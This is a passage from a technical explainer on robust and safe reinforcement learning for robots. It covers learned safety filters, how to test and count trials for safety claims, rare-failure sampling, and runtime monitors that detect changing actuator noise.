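Training against an opponent made the ant perform very poorly even without disturbances. The new method had the highest average in every column, although its lead on the hopper under the strongest attack is within the margin of error. That attack still reduced the new method's reward by more than half on the ant and by three quarters on the hopper. Training with random noise raised the hopper's reward under random noise from 2,145 to 2,814 but lowered the ant's from 5,447 to 4,766.

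All these scores are rewards, so they do not measure how often the robots fell. An opponent that minimises reward causes falls only where they greatly reduce the reward, and the policy may accept a rare fall if the risky route yields enough reward. For safety, the engineer has to add a failure penalty here too.

The form of the noise also limits what such training covers. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) prepares policies for gain errors that stay constant during an episode. It does not cover delays or actuators that reach their limits, because these change the system's dynamics.

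### Learning the filter and the policy together

All these methods let the policy fail during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on an expensive machine. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent failures during training without knowing the dynamics in advance. "Dyna-style" means that the learner trains in a model it has learned from data.

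The method repeats four steps:

1. Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state from recorded data. Where they disagree, the method treats the model as unreliable.
2. A safety filter trains inside the model. It has to avoid both the failure set and the unreliable regions.
3. The policy trains with this filter, in the model and on the real system, and pays a penalty for each correction.
4. The new data from the real system enlarge the reliable region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

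In each state, the filter divides the possible commands with a straight cut and moves any command on the wrong side to the nearest permitted one. A second network chooses the cut by outputting a vector u of length between 0 and 1. Its direction sets which side is permitted, and its length sets how much the filter blocks. When the command is a single number between −1 and 1, u = 0.25 permits commands of at least −0.5, and u = 0.9 permits only those of at least 0.8. Training rewards the filter for every step inside the safe and reliable region, and penalises long vectors so that it does not block more than necessary.

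Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that must carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of a track, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs per task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods, and no cart run had more than one failure. It earned more reward than the other safe methods on the cart and about as much as the best of them on the walker, but less than a similar learner without a filter.

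The failure counts exclude the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data and the walker needed 4 million. An engineer without existing logs would need a safe way to collect it.

The learned filter is also not proven safe on the real system. In a test on the cart, the model's one-step predictions were accurate throughout the sampled part of the region treated as reliable, but small errors can add up over many steps. The paper derives a lower limit on the average time to failure from the filter's value estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a value of 90, for example, the average is at least 298 steps. This limit is only as accurate as the learned estimate and the model, and a high average does not rule out early failures.

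These results also do not measure tolerance to motor noise, because the exploration noise during training enters before the filter and the experiments added no noise after it. The method could in principle learn about noise that acts after the filter, since the recorded next states would include its effects.

### Choosing a method

Entropy and failure penalties are a sensible first choice when a simulator is available, failures in it have little consequence, and nobody knows the form of the noise. They work with standard software, but they require a task that allows a safer route. Training against worst-case disturbances makes more sense when the engineer knows a bound on the noise and expects errors that persist in a harmful direction. The method of Nie and colleagues is the better-supported choice in that case. For ordinary random noise, simple noise injection is worth testing first because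 it takes little effort.

The Dyna-style method suits machines that have no good simulator but plenty of logged data, and whose owners can tolerate an occasional failure. If even one failure is unacceptable, the method's learned filter is not enough, and the machine needs a shield with a certified safe set or backup policy.

The same is true whenever the engineer has to state a safety probability. At a temperature of 0.9, the pendulum had no recorded failures with noise of up to ±1.6, but failed in 6% of episodes at ±1.8 and 34% at ±2.0. The policy was trained without noise, so the engineer could not have known beforehand where the failures would begin.

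## Testing a guarantee and judging a published claim

A trained policy can begin to fail at a noise level nobody predicted, and so can a certified shield if one of its assumptions is wrong. Anyone judging a safety claim should first write it out in full, because "99% safe" could mean over one step or over an hour of operation, and from an average starting state or from the worst one.

### Writing out the claim

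A full claim names the system, the noise, the horizon, the safety probability, the confidence level and the starting states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a planner that steers a four-legged robot through an obstacle course, using a set computed in advance on a grid. Its claim comes to this:

| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| System | A model with four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed |
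| Noise | Any disturbance of the robot's velocity up to 0.5 m/s |
| Horizon | 90 seconds |
| Safety probability | 1, as long as the noise stays within the bound |
| Confidence level | None, because the bound is an assumption |
| Starting states | Every state in the computed set |

Mestres and colleagues distinguish guarantees with a single probability, which require the mean or variance of the safety margin, from guarantees that add a confidence level, which require only samples. But engineers usually estimate means and variances from samples too, so a claim without a confidence level may leave out the uncertainty of those estimates and is worth checking.

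The starting states matter because an average can hide a dangerous one. The robot beside the ledge had a 10.8% risk of falling within two steps if it started in cell 1, 0.64% in cell 2 and none in cell 3. If a tester picks the starting cell at random, about 3.8% of runs fail. This is below the 5% failure rate that a 95% guarantee allows, even though the guarantee is false for cell 1.

### Attacking the assumptions

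The next step is to look for conditions that would make each part of the claim false. The planner's model leaves out the four-legged robot's 12 joints, so any difference between the planned velocity and what the legs deliver has to fit within the 0.5 m/s, along with the effects of pushes and slippery ground. The planner also needs a complete map in advance, and the experiments used a motion-capture system to locate the robot, neither of which a robot would have outdoors.

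The researchers ran 100 simulated trials at each of three disturbance levels. Of the trials that reached the goal, 100% were free of collisions without disturbances, 99% at 0.2 m/s and 81% at 0.4 m/s. Although 0.4 m/s is below the bound of 0.5 m/s, the disturbance and the model error together could exceed it, according to the paper. The paper also uses σ for the disturbance level, which is the usual symbol for a standard deviation. If σ is a standard deviation here and the noise was Gaussian, single disturbances at the 0.4 m/s level would exceed 0.5 m/s 21% of the time. The collisions were shallow, averaging 4.8 cm at their deepest, which is within the error of a grid with points 10 cm apart. A buyer should therefore add a margin of at least one grid spacing around every obstacle.

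A theorem can cover one version of a shield but not another. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training is safe if every run starts in the safe set, the dynamics never change and the filter is perfect. They tested two filters on a simulated car. Before accepting an action, the first filter simulated a backup manoeuvre ending in a full stop, and it had no violations across five random seeds. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, because the network's errors broke the assumption that the filter is perfect.

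### How many runs a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p per run, it completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, which is about 3/n. Showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 runs if no failures are allowed, about 4,700 if one is allowed, and about 6,300 if two are.

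As with the samples for a shield, the tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand. If the tester extends the test to 4,700 runs whenever the first 3,000 contain one failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A system with half the permitted failure rate gets through 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, so the test is practical only for systems much safer than the claim.

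Published tests are usually far smaller. The gatekeeper of Cherenson and colleagues was safe in 24 of 25 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99.9% for its true safety rate. The 15-episode evaluations of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are weak evidence that a policy meets a 95% threshold, because a policy that fails in 10% of episodes, twice the permitted rate, would complete 15 episodes without a failure 21% of the time. Pooling the three random seeds does not fully solve this, because each seed produces a different policy and a buyer receives only one.

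A proof does not depend on such runs, but its assumptions may be based on data. If so, the tester should ask how many samples there were, whether they were independent, and whether they came from the real machine.

The definition of failure also needs checking. *SafeMind* (2026), a control framework for four-legged robots, reports no failures in 200 episodes of each of four stress tests: a 50-newton push, a sudden loss of friction, 0.3 seconds without perception, and a 10 cm drop. This supports a failure rate below 1.5% in each test. But the same table lists a violation rate of 1.1% to 2.4%, so the robot evidently broke safety limits in ways that did not count as failures. The violation rate is the relevant figure for a claim that the system never enters the failure set.

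### What hardware trials can show

Hardware tests use even fewer trials. The four-legged robot's planner avoided collisions in all ten trials, in which people pushed and dragged the robot and it crossed slippery ground. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) likewise uses ten arrangements of start, goal and obstacle, the same ten for every filter. The obstacle is close to the direct path, so the robot would be expected to hit it without a filter. This makes the comparison fair and avoids counting easy runs as successes, but ten is still a small number.

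Small trials also make it hard to rank methods. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports ten trials per method with a delivery robot, in which the best planner without a filter succeeded seven times. Even ten successes out of ten with a filter would not establish that the filter is better. If the two methods were equally good and there were three failures in the 20 trials, all three would fall on the planner without a filter about 11% of the time.

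*FAITH* (2026) describes its humanoid robot trials as qualitative and gives no safety statistics for them. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested each filter in 1,000 simulated episodes of a four-legged robot jumping a gap, then showed the jump on hardware. It reports safety and task success separately, which is good practice because a robot can stay safe by not moving. In its tests, a filter trained only to avoid failure rarely completed the jump.

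Hardware trials are more useful for checking the noise model than for estimating the failure rate. Ten trials of ten minutes each, at ten steps per second, produce only ten outcomes but 60,000 residuals. The residuals can reveal a bias, a wrong standard deviation or correlation in time long before the outcomes could reveal a failure rate of 1%. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) found far larger model errors on a real robot arm than in simulation, and an ordinary barrier filter broke its safety limit on the real arm.

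### Tests that random runs miss

Random runs mostly test ordinary noise in ordinary states. Suppose the car's braking error is spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s², varies independently at each step, and a stop takes 20 steps. The chance that all 20 errors fall in the worst tenth of that range is one in 10²⁰, so random testing will almost certainly miss the worst case that the guarantee covers. The tester has to create such cases deliberately and add the noise after the shield has acted.

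| Test | How to set it up | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger noise | Multiply every noise value by 1.2, 1.5 and 2 | The noise bound or standard deviation |
| Heavy tails | Use Laplace noise with the same standard deviation | The assumed rarity of large values |
| Constant bias | Push in the most harmful direction for the whole run | The assumption that errors cancel |
| Correlated noise | Use w(t+1) = 0.9w(t) + 0.44ε(t), where ε has the original standard deviation | Independence between steps |
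| Edge starts | Start every run on the edge of the safe set | Averages over starting states |

The factor 0.44 keeps the overall standard deviation unchanged, so any extra failures come from the correlation alone.

A failed test refutes a claim only if the test stayed within the claim's assumptions. A worst-case guarantee covers a constant push within the noise bound, so a single failure under such a push refutes it. If the guarantee assumes independent noise, failures under correlated noise do not refute it, but they show how much safety depends on that assumption. The same applies to assumptions about how other objects move. In a hardware test by So and colleagues, the filters had been trained with a drone that flies straight at constant speed. When the real drone turned into the robot's path, a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability did not prevent a collision.

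### Sampling rare failures

When failures are very rare, counting them directly may take too long even in a simulator. In the recentring example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 causes a failure on 0.006% of steps. Estimating this probability to within about 10% takes roughly 1.6 million simulated steps.

Importance sampling makes failures common in testing, then weights them to estimate their original probability. The tester draws the noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that 32% of the draws cause a failure, and weights each failure by its probability density under the original noise divided by its density under the wider noise. A draw just beyond the edge at 1 counts as 0.0022 of a failure, and a draw at 1.5 as about 0.0000002. Averaging the weights over all draws, with non-failures counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original probability. About 1,750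 draws give the same accuracy as 1.6 million direct ones.

In long runs, the weights of many steps multiply, and a few runs can dominate the result. Splitting avoids this. The tester sets several levels between the start and failure, simulates until some runs reach the first level, and restarts many copies from there. If a tenth of the runs get from each level to the next and failure is the fourth level, the failure probability is about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per level, this takes 4,000 runs. Direct simulation with the same number of runs would probably produce no failures.

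Both methods estimate the risk under the assumed noise, so they cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong.

### Monitoring the noise in use

Noise can also change after a system has passed every test, for instance as an actuator wears. A monitor compares commanded and executed actions during operation. It must use the command the shield sent, because otherwise every correction by the shield would look like noise. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) builds its disturbance estimate on the applied command for this reason. It also proves a bound on the estimate's error, provided the engineer knows how fast the disturbance can change.

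A good monitor should react quickly but seldom raise a false alarm, even though it checks at every step. Recent methods do this with a betting score. Suppose the monitor is testing whether the standard deviation in the recentring example has risen from 0.25 to 0.30. The score starts at 1. After each step, the monitor multiplies it by the residual's probability density under the new value divided by its density under the old one. A residual of 0 multiplies the score by 0.83, and a residual of 0.75 multiplies it by 3.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the noise has not changed, the expected score stays at 1, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the run lasts.

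If the true standard deviation is 0.30, the score typically reaches 20 after about 80 steps, or eight seconds at ten steps per second. The first failure takes about two minutes on average and has about a 7% chance of coming within those 80 steps. The monitor therefore usually gives a useful warning of gradual wear, but it gives no warning of a rare fault that causes a failure the first time it occurs.

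*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models with probability intervals, the kind that robust shields use. In its example, a robot on a line should complete 65% to 85% of its moves, but wind raises the rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 75% of all moves succeed, so a monitor that only counts successes does not detect the problem. The monitor must also track direction or position. In tests on small grids, a monitor that used the robot's coordinates detected nearly twice as many mismatches as the same monitor without them.

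Across 925 test cases, the false alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5% in every case where the model was correct. The general version of the new monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Two older types of monitor missed 15.8% and 21.5% of those runs.

Small changes can take a long time to detect. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents three monitors that check whether a certificate, such as a barrier function, still changes on average as its proof requires. When a controller's commands were weakened by 20%, all three monitors detected it in all 50 runs, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. At ten observations per second, that is about two to four minutes. When the commands were weakened by 5%, the monitors raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of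 the 50 runs. The paper's theoretical limit on the delay quadruples when the evidence per step is half as strong.

### Acting on an alarm

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, connected a similar monitor to an emergency stop. A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy attempted three tasks with six injected faults, including commands rotated by 90 to 180 degrees, a dead zone for small commands, and a constant push of 10 or 25 newtons. The stop reduced the number of runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19 out of 180. The arm completed few tasks either way, 12 without the stop and 10 with it.

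Most of the remaining failures happened too fast for the monitor to catch. Under some faults the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. The monitor was already using a setting that favours early alarms. This setting raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to 27% per run, although no fault-free run triggered an alarm. With the standard setting, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the 180 runs.

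An alarm also does not mean a failure is close. In one of their simulated systems, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, yet none of them became unsafe.

The right response depends on the machine. The arm could lock its joints, but a drone has to keep flying on noisy commands, and its backup policy may have been certified only for the old noise. Tightening the shield can also come too late. If the car's noise bound rises from 1 to 2 m/s², its worst-case stopping distance from 10 m/s grows from 12.5 to 16.7 m, so a car moving at that speed 13 m from an obstacle is already too close to guarantee a stop. An engineer who expects such changes should compute the safe set for the larger bound from the start and set the monitor to raise an alarm well before the noise reaches that bound.

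Other systems adjust continuously. The robot-arm controller with conformal bounds keeps resetting its error limit to cover about 90% of recent errors. A fixed limit from old data did not follow changes in the variance. At ten steps per second, 90% coverage still leaves about one error per second outside the limit. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) recalibrates its alarm threshold in a similar way, but it predicts safety several steps ahead, so it has to wait that many steps to learn whether a prediction was right. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) stops the robot when the filter can find no action whose predicted outcome is certain enough.

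### Signs of a failing shield

| Sign | What it points to | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent intervention | A policy trained without the shield, an overly cautious noise bound, or a new bias towards the edge | Whether the residuals have changed since the acceptance test |
| No permitted action | A broken assumption, a solver error, or different noise bounds in the safe set and the check | The last state in which the shield still had a permitted action |
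| Chattering at the edge | A policy that keeps proposing actions the shield blocks | Whether training included the shield |
| Residuals outside the bound | A wrong noise bound, a new load, wear, or sensor error | Whether a second sensor shows the same error |

If the shield overrides nearly every action, a test record with no safety violations mainly reflects the backup policy and provides little evidence about the learned one. Test reports should therefore state how often the shield intervened.

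An empty set of permitted actions is the most serious sign of trouble for a shield with a worst-case guarantee. If the system started in the safe set and the shield now finds no safe command, the model, the noise bound or the software is wrong. The shield must still do something, so the claim should cover its fallback behaviour. *FAITH*, for example, chooses actions that come close to minimising the worst harm it predicts.

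Chattering is often a sign that the policy was trained without the shield, and Oh and colleagues recommend training it with the same filter it will use in operation. If chattering begins only after months of operation, the cause is different because the policy has not changed, and the engineer should check the residuals.

A single residual outside a hard bound refutes the bound, unless the sensor is at fault. If the noise is assumed to be Gaussian, the engineer has to compare the number of large residuals with the number expected. At ten steps per second, residuals beyond four standard deviations should occur about twice an hour, so ten in an hour are cause for concern.
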